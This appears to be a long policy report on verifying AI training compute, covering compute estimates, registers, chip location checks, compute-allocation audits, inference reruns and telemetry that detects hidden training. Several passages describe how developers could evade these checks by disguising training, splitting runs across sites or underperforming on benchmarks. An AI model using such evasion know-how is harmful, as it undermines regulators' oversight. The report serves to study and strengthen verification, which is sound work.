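Energy use gives a third estimate. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 H100s running for 52 days use about 17.5 gigawatt-hours. A meter reading of half that would suggest many of the chips stood idle. A reading close to 17.5 gigawatt-hours would show that they were busy, but not whether they were training the final model or running experiments.

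All the figures discussed so far come from the company. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing them won't expose a company that falsifies them consistently. If the company rents its chips, the regulator can check the figures with the cloud provider, whose records also show how the chips were connected. Renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks is a strong sign of a large training run.

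A rental bill gives only an upper limit on training compute, but this may be enough to clear a small company. An H100 running at its theoretical peak with 8-bit numbers completes about 7.1 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a customer that rented fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours can't have reached 10^25 FLOP with them. It may have rented more elsewhere, so officials would need to ask every large provider.

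A cloud provider's confirmation is less reliable if the provider and the developer belong to the same group. About three-quarters of data centres are also outside Europe, and the Commission can't easily legally compel their owners to answer. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud provider for the records and submits them as proof.

Officials can also estimate compute from benchmark scores, as Epoch AI does. This requires no confidential information, so it suits spot checks on models declared far below the threshold. The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so there is little reason for suspicion if a model declared at 6 × 10^24 FLOP scores like one trained with 10^25. A model declared at 10^24 that scores like one trained with 3 × 10^25 would justify a letter asking the developer to explain. There may be an innocent explanation, such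 as distillation or a better training method. A dishonest developer could evade this check by making its model do badly on the tests.

### Looking for runs that nobody declared

When a company declares nothing, the regulator has to find out who has enough chips for a large training run. Owning a large cluster isn't an offence, so in the EU the regulator must then check whether any of the companies that have one has put a model on the market without notifying.

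**Customer identification.** Banks have to identify their customers to prevent money laundering, and similar rules for cloud companies would show who rents large numbers of chips. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024) describes a proposal that would have required American cloud companies to identify the real owner behind every account, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came partly from the now-revoked executive order on AI.

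The American export rule of November 2026 requires chip suppliers to ask about a data centre's customers. It is meant to find companies from China or certain other countries that rent more than about 760 H100s, not to find large training runs. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also applies if the data centre's direct customer is from elsewhere but trains models for a Chinese company.

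The supplier can't protect itself by not asking about a data centre's customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. If the data centre won't give information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. The supplier should also keep records of the data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and chips already in place may need a new authorisation if the customers change.

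A general reporting rule with the same threshold would reveal 90-day training runs of about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP or more. It would also flag scientific computing laboratories and companies that only run finished models. A customer could avoid the rule by renting 500 chips from each of four suppliers.

**Cluster registers.** A register lists large clusters and their owners, so it includes companies that use their own chips instead of renting them. Regulators could start with public statements, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, and then require owners to report. The revoked American order set its reporting threshold at 100,000 H100s, which is far too high to find runs near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A register would have to start at about 1,600 H100s to include every cluster that could complete 10^25 FLOP within 180 days. Many of those clusters would only be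 running models for customers.

Malaysia is planning something similar. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

**Sales records.** Chip vendors could report large sales, which would show where clusters should be, but not where smuggled chips end up. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains that a shell company typically imports chips legally into a third country, has them relabelled and shipped to China, and then disappears. The shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

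Even good records can miss enough chips for a large run. Suppose vendors have sold a million H100s and regulators can account for 97% of them. The missing 30,000 could complete 10^26 FLOP in 96 days. But some of the missing chips will be broken, in storage or resold with poor paperwork, so a gap in the records is weak evidence of a hidden cluster.

**Electricity and satellite images.** Erben and colleagues regard monitoring electricity use and satellite images as a last resort against companies already under suspicion, because it is intrusive. Larger runs are easier to detect this way. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 45 megawatts, which requires a large grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes 4.5 megawatts and might fit into an existing data centre with no visible change. Even if analysts could reliably identify every site above 20 megawatts,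 a site just below that could complete 10^25 FLOP in three weeks.

The EU's energy reporting starts at 500 kilowatts, so it should already include any European data centre that could complete such a run in 90 days, but it does not identify which ones have AI chips. Photographs and electricity bills do not show what the chips are computing.

**Whistleblowers.** Employees can reveal a training run of any size, and they may know what it was for. The EU's AI Office has a tool that lets them report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A separate complaints form for the public isn't anonymous and doesn't cover the duties of model providers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about that model through their own channel. In the United States, the Senate unanimously passed a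 bill in May 2026 creating a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). Whistleblowers can be mistaken or have a grudge, so officials still need records to confirm their reports.

The table gives the smallest training run each method would reveal, assuming 90 days on H100s at 40% utilisation. The figures for sales records and satellite images are assumptions.

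| Method and line | What it reveals | Smallest run (FLOP) | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks from 760 chips | Who rents large amounts of computing | 2.4 × 10^24 | Running models, scientific computing |
| Register from 1,600 chips | Where clusters are and who owns them | 5 × 10^24 | Running models |
| Register from 100,000 chips | The very largest clusters | 3.1 × 10^26 | Running models |
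| Sales reports from 1,000 chips | Who is accumulating chips | 3.1 × 10^24 | Resale, storage, broken chips |
| Energy reports from 0.5 MW | Sites with enough power | 1.1 × 10^24 | Ordinary data centres |
| Satellite images from 20 MW | Large new sites | 4.4 × 10^25 | Ordinary data centres, other industry |
| Whistleblowers | What a company is doing | No minimum | Mistakes and grudges |

Using several methods together helps, but less than it would if they were independent. Four independent methods, each with a 50% chance of finding a run, would together miss only one run in 16. In practice, the same evasion can defeat several methods. A company that runs smuggled chips in its own unregistered building escapes customer checks, the register and the sales records. Electricity data and employees are then the most useful sources, because they don't depend on knowing where the chips went.

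### Training spread over many sites

Registers and satellite images work best if each large run takes place at a single site. Developers prefer to use one site because the chips have to exchange results constantly during training. They can split a run among several data centres, but this makes training somewhat slower. Methods that exchange results less often reduce the slowdown.

Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would use 1.4 megawatts per site. Together they could complete 10^25 FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation, or in 39 days if the distance between them cut utilisation to 30%. None of the ten would appear in a register that only listed sites with at least 1,600 chips.

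Lawmakers can respond by counting linked sites together. According to Katten, the American export rule does this for data centres that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a single whole. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) concludes that companies can't necessarily assess each facility on its own.

This is fairly easy to enforce if one company owns all ten sites and has a complete list of them. If the sites have ten different owners, each may know only about its own part of the run, so the regulator has to compare their customer records. A customer could also sign each contract through a different subsidiary, so the records need to name the ultimate owner. But a company that spreads a run to hide it needs more suppliers and more employees, who might report it.

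### Checks built into the chips

Another approach is to have chips log their activity. Under Shavit's 2023 proposal, as Erben and colleagues summarise it, regulators would regularly inspect these logs, and someone would monitor the supply chain so that the regulators know which chips exist.

Inspectors could look for undeclared training runs by examining a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them to train a model, which would take 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors pick 60 chips at random, the chance that at least one comes from the secret run is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If the company used only 500 chips, inspectors would need to pick about 600 for the same chance, but the run would take more than a year and a half. A sample can't include chips that the inspectors don't know about, so the method depends on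 good sales records.

A chip can sign its log with a secret key so that the owner can't alter it later. If every chip signed a count of its operations, a regulator could add up the counts instead of relying on the company's utilisation figure. In the earlier example, this would show whether the 10,000 chips performed 1.8 × 10^25 operations. To show which of them trained the model, the log would need more detail, perhaps including fingerprints of the weights in memory, and companies would worry about revealing their secrets. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for such a system wasn't available yet, and that using it everywhere would take a concerted effort by governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers.

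**Location checks** are much closer to general use. Transformer describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with its signed identity. The round-trip delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

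A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but can't make it arrive sooner. A slow network may make an honest owner's chip seem too far away, so a long delay justifies another test or a visit, not an immediate penalty. A chip that stays offline sends no answer, which also calls for a visit. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of the location check on H100s. Even a perfect check shows only that the chip is where it should be, and a company can still carry out an undeclared run there.

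The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced chips to provide some way to check on the chips. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepted on-site audits, certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips, or signals of the kind just described. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements, but Nvidia didn't confirm this.

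A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland reported in December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

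That same week, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as a single cluster at the revoked order's reporting threshold would contain. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply. Because Nvidia would be checking its own customers, a regulator would want to see the raw results.

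**Licences that expire.** The Chip Security Act wouldn't allow anyone to switch off a chip found in the wrong country. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill doesn't require a "kill switch" or anything else that may hinder a chip's functioning. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before it connected.

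If the licences expired, a thief would have only a limited time to use stolen chips. 10,000 stolen H100s could still complete about 10^25 FLOP with 30 days left on their licences, or 2.4 × 10^24 with seven days left. Shorter licences therefore give better protection, but they also make lawful owners more dependent on whoever issues them. A technical failure or a political dispute could stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

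### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Neither account mentions a dispute about training compute.

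If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September, after incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases. One industry executive quoted by Help Net Security expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

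American authorities have mostly focused on hardware. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, is under criminal investigation over alleged smuggling to China. The company says it complies with export law and will cooperate.

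The new export rule may face a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule departs from the Commerce Department's earlier position on cloud computing, and that the department had supported a bill to give it this power. The defence bill could settle the question, since it is also due to include provisions on Chinese companies' remote access to chips. Data centres that already provide more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

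## Auditing how a company uses its chips

To enforce a training threshold, a regulator has to check one number for each model, the total computation used to train it. Some proposals would instead limit the share of a company's computation that goes into research. Enforcing such a limit requires accounting for every chip available to the company, including idle ones. A cap on the company's total capacity to run models would require similar accounting.

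The AI Futures Project proposed a limit of this kind in August 2026. AI companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The aim is to slow the development of dangerous models while letting companies earn money from the models they already have. No government has adopted the idea.

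*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the fullest description of the accounts such a rule would need. The company would log each job, convert its use of different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose, estimate how much of its hardware sat idle, and publish the result. An outside auditor would then verify it.

### Logging every job

Each entry in the log gives the number of GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. The other details depend on the kind of work:

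- For a research job, the company records the employee responsible, the code and the datasets, with links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started.
- When a customer uses a model, the company records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later goes into training.
- When its own staff use a model, the company records the same details and adds links to any research jobs they launched through it.
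- For software that monitors other jobs, the company records which jobs it watched.

One entry in Dean and Larsen's illustration lists a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, along with an employee's user name, a training script and a dataset name.

The links are there because AI agents can start jobs themselves. An employee might ask an agent to improve some training code, and the agent might launch hundreds of experiments overnight. The links let an auditor trace all of them back to one person and one purpose.

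The same log could help enforce another AI Futures Project proposal, which would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. An auditor would look up which models the company's staff had used and what they had used them for.

### Converting chips into one unit

A large company may own several generations of Nvidia chips as well as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. These chips do different amounts of computation in an hour, so the company has to convert all its chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents.

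The simplest conversion uses peak speed. With 16-bit numbers, an A100 is a little under a third as fast as an H100, so 1,000 A100-hours count as about 315 H100-hours. The ratio changes with the number format. 8-bit floating-point numbers speed up an H100 but not an A100, so for such work 1,000 A100-hours count as only about 160 H100-hours.

Memory complicates this further, because it often limits how many users a chip can serve. An H200 calculates at the same speed as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Suppose a company uses 60,000 H100s for research and 40,000 H200s to serve customers. The share of its compute that goes to customers is 40% if measured by speed and 54% if measured by memory. If the law required at least half, the company would comply only if compute were measured by memory.

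Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios. A regulator would do better to set the ratios itself before the reporting period, because otherwise companies will choose the ones that suit them.

### Sorting the work

The company then has to decide which jobs make its models more capable. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. This includes training better models, experimenting with algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and running models to support any of these. AI systems and people would share the work of classifying the entries.

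Safeguard classifiers, the models that check customers' requests for misuse, have their own category. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want accounting standards that don't discourage companies from reducing risk. Counting this monitoring as research would discourage it, because a company could get under its limit by monitoring less.

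Idle compute includes spare chips kept to replace broken ones, chips under repair, and new racks the company hasn't started using.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an imaginary company. If it had 100,000 H100-equivalents, it would have 33.6 million GPU-hours to account for in two weeks:

| Use | Share | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 21.5 million |
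| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% | 0.7 million |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 6.4 million |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 1.3 million |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 1.3 million |
| Idle | 7% | 2.4 million |

The first two rows add up to the 66% that goes into capabilities. In a second example, where the company slows down, this share falls to 20% and customers get 51%.

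Even 20% of this fleet provides 6.7 million GPU-hours every two weeks, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the company ran no experiments, it could train a model close to the EU's threshold in that time. A limit on the share also allows more research as the company buys more chips. Once the fleet is 3.3 times as large, 20% of it provides as much research compute as 66% did before. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that takes about 16 months.

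The AI Futures Project also criticizes fixed shares, including its own, because most of the extra time they gain comes while models are still relatively weak. It would prefer to slow down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models can help with safety research.

### Publishing the accounts

Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks. It would give the share of compute in each category, the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

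The company would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classed as not improving capabilities, drawn at random, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. If a tenth of the compute in this category went to capability work, the chance of drawing at least one such project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 45% for one report but 97% over six reports. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capability work from its description.

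They would start by making the report part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it into financial reports or a regulation with tougher penalties. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is small compared with what a company could gain. Renting 100,000 H100s for two weeks at $2 an hour costs $67 million.

A report can be wrong because executives lie or because employees deceive the executives. It can also be wrong without anyone lying, if people who benefit from a generous reading of a category gradually get used to it. Dean and Larsen expect legal liability to help with all three problems, since a board responsible for the figures will want to check them.

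### Checking the totals

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their method could verify a real slowdown, because companies would have too much to gain from misreporting. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tries to cheat.

The AI Futures Project wants auditors inside the companies, with as much access as a privileged employee. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, which is a partial precedent. The project thinks that interviewing employees and protecting whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

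An auditor would sensibly begin with the number of chips. Purchase records, minus the chips the company has sold or scrapped, should match both the chips at its sites and those in its log. If a company has bought 102,000 chips and its log covers 100,000, the other 2,000 could have provided 672,000 GPU-hours in two weeks, or 2% of the logged chips' capacity. The unlogged chips may be in a warehouse, where the auditor can count them.

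Auditors can also check electricity use, but they have to know how much power servers draw in practice. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an experiment in which servers with eight H100s drew at most 8.4 kilowatts each during training, 18% below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts. At 8.4 kilowatts, the 12,500 servers in a fleet of 100,000 chips would use about 35 gigawatt-hours in two weeks. An auditor who relied on the manufacturer's rating would expect 43 gigawatt-hours and wrongly conclude that nearly a fifth of the fleet had been switched off.

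The electricity bill is less useful for checking how many chips were idle. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a data centre still draws 20 to 25% of its full power when its chips are idle, so if 7% of the fleet is idle, consumption falls by only about 5%. In the experiment with the H100 servers, changing the batch size, the amount of data processed in each training step, also significantly altered power use. An auditor can use the bill to confirm that most of the fleet was busy, but not to tell 7% idle from 3%.

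### Rerunning jobs

An auditor can test whether a job was what the company claims by running it again. But a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, partly because it normally chooses each token with some randomness. Chips also round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests even with random token choice turned off.

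Their method works around this in four steps:

1. The company keeps the prompt, the answer and the "seed", a number that determines all the random choices.
2. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model.
3. For each position in the answer, the auditor's computer works out which token the model would have chosen with that seed.
4. The auditor compares these tokens with the company's answer and measures how far apart they are.

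If the company is honest, more than 98% of the tokens match exactly, and rounding causes the other mismatches. If it used a different model or different settings, the mismatch is larger. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. With 300 tokens of output, it scored above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Small changes to the settings are harder to detect, especially if the auditor and the company use different types of chip.

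Some companies may not have the rounding problem. In the forum discussion *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one participant reports that DeepSeek V4's code for running the model always gives identical results. An auditor could then look for an exact match.

Rerunning a request takes little compute because a model can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as it can generate one. If customers use 51% of the fleet, their requests take 17.1 million GPU-hours in two weeks. The auditor would need roughly 340 to 570 GPU-hours to rerun one request in 10,000, which is one or two chips running for the two weeks. By contrast, a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a computation is correct without revealing its contents, took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

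Companies have their own reasons to install such a system. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug that made Anthropic's models worse for weeks before anyone found it, and regular reruns could reveal such bugs sooner. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses the same technique to catch someone who hides pieces of a model's weights in its answers. It proposes running the checks on a separate, isolated server and reports that they would slow such theft at least 200-fold, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. If that rate applied to individual answers, an auditor who checked a million would get about 100 false alarms.

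A rerun shows that a particular model produced a particular answer, but not who asked for it or what they did with it. An employee who generates training data uses the model in the same way as a customer who wants a report, so the auditor also needs to check that the customer exists and paid.

### Telling training from inference

Auditors can also get clues about how chips are being used from their physical behaviour. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, typically about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Chips that answer customers' requests don't share a rhythm, because requests arrive at random. Researchers have tried to detect this difference inside the chip, on its power cable and at the meter for a whole site.

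*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used counters that Nvidia already builds into its chips. Once a second, software reads nine values, such as temperature, power and memory use, without looking at the model or the data. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around a chip's power cable to measure the current 10 million times a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter for an entire data centre. The meter needs only two readings a second.

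| Method | Evidence | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters in the chip | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | Detects 43–87% |
| Probe on the power cable | 1,610 recordings from a single H200 | 97% accuracy | Detects 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Meter for the whole site | Simulated data only | Detects at least 96% in five minutes | Detects at least 87% over a day |

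The results for disguised work in the first two rows come from detectors that had not seen that disguise. Rahman and Tajdari's detector did much better when training used several chips at once, catching at least 99.6% of it. That is encouraging, since no one can train a frontier model on a single chip.

The company's software reads the counters and could report false values, so Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs tamper-resistant hardware and signed readings. An auditor can own the probe or the meter, but a probe on every chip would be a lot of equipment to maintain.

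Disguising a training run also makes it less efficient. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28 to 69%. In small experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the only disguise that defeated their detector raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267%.

False alarms would be a problem in a large fleet. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the undisguised work that wasn't training. If 80,000 of a company's chips were doing something other than training, the detector would wrongly flag about 2,400 of them at any moment at that rate. The auditor would have to test the same chips repeatedly or use a stricter setting that misses more real training. Kimpson and colleagues note that their meter detects a regular rhythm, which some work other than training also has.

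All of these methods can only partly verify compliance with a cap on research, because much research consists of running models. Reinforcement learning, generating synthetic data and using AI agents to write code all involve inference, and Dean and Larsen count that inference as capability work when it helps to build better models. An auditor who finds no training on a cluster therefore can't conclude that the cluster is serving customers.

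### A two-week audit

Suppose the law caps capability work at 20% and a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents reports exactly that. The number of chips matches its purchases, the electricity bill is plausible and the sampled jobs rerun correctly. If the remaining error is 6% of all the company's GPU-hours, the sum is:

- 100,000 chips × 336 hours = 33.6 million GPU-hours
- 6% of 33.6 million ≈ 2.0 million unexplained GPU-hours
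- 2.0 million × 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation

This is the work of 6,000 chips running continuously. The true share of capability work could then be as high as 26%, so the company might be doing 30% more of it than it reported. If every report had the same gap and the company used all the compute in the gap to train one model, the training would reach 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks. If the company had to disguise the training and lost as much efficiency as Kimpson and colleagues measured, the 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP would achieve only as much as 0.8 to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of ordinary training.

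The result is very different if the 6% is a share of the reported capability work. The uncertainty would be about 400,000 GPU-hours, or 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the true share would lie between 18.8% and 21.2%. A law that set a permitted error would have to specify which total the percentage applies to.

Unexplained hours may come from hidden research, but they can also come from jobs that crash before anyone logs them or from small errors in clocks and conversion ratios. A regulator could still count every unexplained hour as capability work. Under a 20% cap, a company that couldn't explain 6% of its hours could then report at most 14% as capability work, and it would gain research time by keeping better records. This would be harsh on companies whose gaps were innocent, so it would make sense to phase the rule in.

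### Research that serves two purposes

The AI Futures Project expects most research to improve both safety and capabilities. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it less likely to do something harmful and also makes it a better product. A company knows far more about its own research than an auditor does, so it will usually have an argument for labeling a project as safety or capabilities research, whichever it prefers.

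Dean and Larsen's definition avoids many of these arguments by counting mixed work as capability work. But safety research with useful side effects then has to compete with ordinary product development for the capped 20%, and a company might drop the safety work first.

The AI Futures Project would instead rely on publication. A company could use the 25% of its compute set aside for safety research however it liked, but it would have to publish the results and nearly all the code. If it used this compute to improve its products, all its competitors would benefit from work that it alone had paid for. Auditors would have access to the full records and could let researchers withhold certain details from publication, such as a model's architecture.

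This could make the safety research less useful, because companies won't want to run published experiments on their best secret code. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting at about 5% and raising the figure once the rules work. Its forecast assumes that 25% used for safety research advances capabilities as much as 5% used for them directly, which would double the real capability share from 5% to 10%.

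It also describes an alternative in which the safety research stays private. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the findings would improve the company's main models.

### Confidential customers and rented chips

Some customers have "zero data retention" contracts, under which the AI company doesn't keep their prompts or answers. The log would contain the account, the model and the number of tokens, but no text to rerun. An auditor can still check whether the number of tokens is consistent with the chip time the company claims. An H100 that runs a model with 100 billion active parameters at 10% utilisation produces about 500 tokens a second, or 1.8 million an hour. If a company claims that a customer used 10,000 GPU-hours, the log should show about 18 billion tokens, and the company should have billed the customer for them. If the log shows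 only 2 billion, the company has to explain what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

When the company does keep data, an auditor can check a sample without reading it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices on every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. The devices calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which the auditor holds the signed hashes while the company holds the data. The auditor later picks a random sample, and the company has to load the matching data into a secure computer, which gives the auditor only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether a job was customer work.

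This conflicts with zero-retention contracts, since the company can't produce data it has deleted. The company could run the check within minutes, before deleting the data, or ask customers to accept a short delay in deletion. Either way, customers would have to trust the secure computer.

A company might also use its work for customers in research, by training on their conversations or by buying data that another firm has generated with the company's models. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither. An auditor could then compare the datasets listed for research jobs with the records of customer use.

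Rented chips don't appear in a company's purchase records, so the auditor needs the cloud provider's bills. Dean and Larsen regard outside compute as one of the most worrying gaps and want each report to rule it out explicitly. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect customers who split up their work to avoid regulation. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this depends on each provider being able to tell what kind of work its chips are doing. Their method suits rented chips well because customers normally can't tamper with the provider's readings.

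The rules should also assign rented chips to the account of the company that decides how to use them. Suppose a cloud company that develops its own models has 200,000 chips and rents 50,000 of them to another developer, which uses them for training. If the cloud company could count those chips as serving customers, they would provide 25 of the 70 percentage points that the AI Futures Project's rule requires.

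### Objections and a slower alternative

Companies may object that competitors could use a fortnightly breakdown to learn when a company has started a large training run or how much computing power it uses on a new method. The Institute for Progress (IFP) considers such concerns manageable. It argues that the leading American and Chinese companies already know most of the general technical facts, and that the public interest in knowing how far AI research has been automated outweighs commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for some information about new breakthroughs.

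IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their compute between training, other research and customers, but it doesn't want the law to require this. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of IFP's proposals by Fist, Khan and colleagues, would limit compulsory publication to information about managing risks. Dean and Larsen want legal liability for the compute figures themselves. Voluntary figures could help researchers follow trends, but they can't support a cap, because the companies closest to the cap would have the most reason not to publish.

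The two also differ on when to act. IFP proposes that the government first define which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. The government would encourage a company to move compute into safety research or customer services only if the company did research of those kinds. Fist and colleagues are not sure that slowing AI research would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate it badly.

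Another objection is that American companies would lose ground to Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, and thinks even a temporary slowdown would be worthwhile. IFP agrees that the United States could probably enforce limits on its own companies today through the threat of legal action alone, but says this might put them at a disadvantage.

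An agreement with China would need checks that work without trust. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or soon. IFP is less optimistic. It says none of the main techniques is mature and, even on a generous count, barely 50 people in the world work on them. It expects that a reliable agreement today would require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. *Notes on software-based compute usage verification* mentions a low-tech possibility, in which an American and a Chinese technician together set up each chip to run an approved model.

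IFP therefore wants government and industry to form a consortium that would develop these techniques and build a pilot data centre to show what they cost in practice. It also proposes a contest. Each team would get a small cluster of less than a megawatt, enough for about 700 H100s, and agree with the other teams on limits to its use. Teams would win prizes for breaking the agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken it. Such a contest could test estimates like Dean and Larsen's 6%.

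## Testing whether a limit treats everyone alike

A compute limit can be neutral in its wording or in its effects. The rule "Nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP" is neutral in its wording because it mentions no technique, company, country or purpose. Its effects are uneven, because it does not restrict a company that could never afford such a run, and it lets a company that finished one last year keep its model.

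A limit can be tested for neutrality by keeping a model's abilities the same and changing something that has no bearing on danger, such as the number format or the owner's nationality. If the legal result changes, the rule isn't neutral in that respect. Legislators often spare small companies on purpose, so unequal treatment isn't always a fault, but they should be able to give a reason for it.

### Techniques

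Two equally capable models should fall on the same side of a limit, however their developers built them. Number formats are the easier case. If two developers each train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations on H100s at 40% utilisation, one using 16-bit numbers and the other 8-bit, the models should perform almost equally well, according to Erben and colleagues. A rule that counts operations puts both above the EU's threshold.

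A rule stated in chip time would treat the two runs differently, because the 16-bit run takes 8.3 million GPU-hours and the 8-bit run takes 4.2 million. A limit of 6.9 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit numbers, would cover only the 16-bit model. Owners of the newest chips would gain most. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that these chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their speed again.

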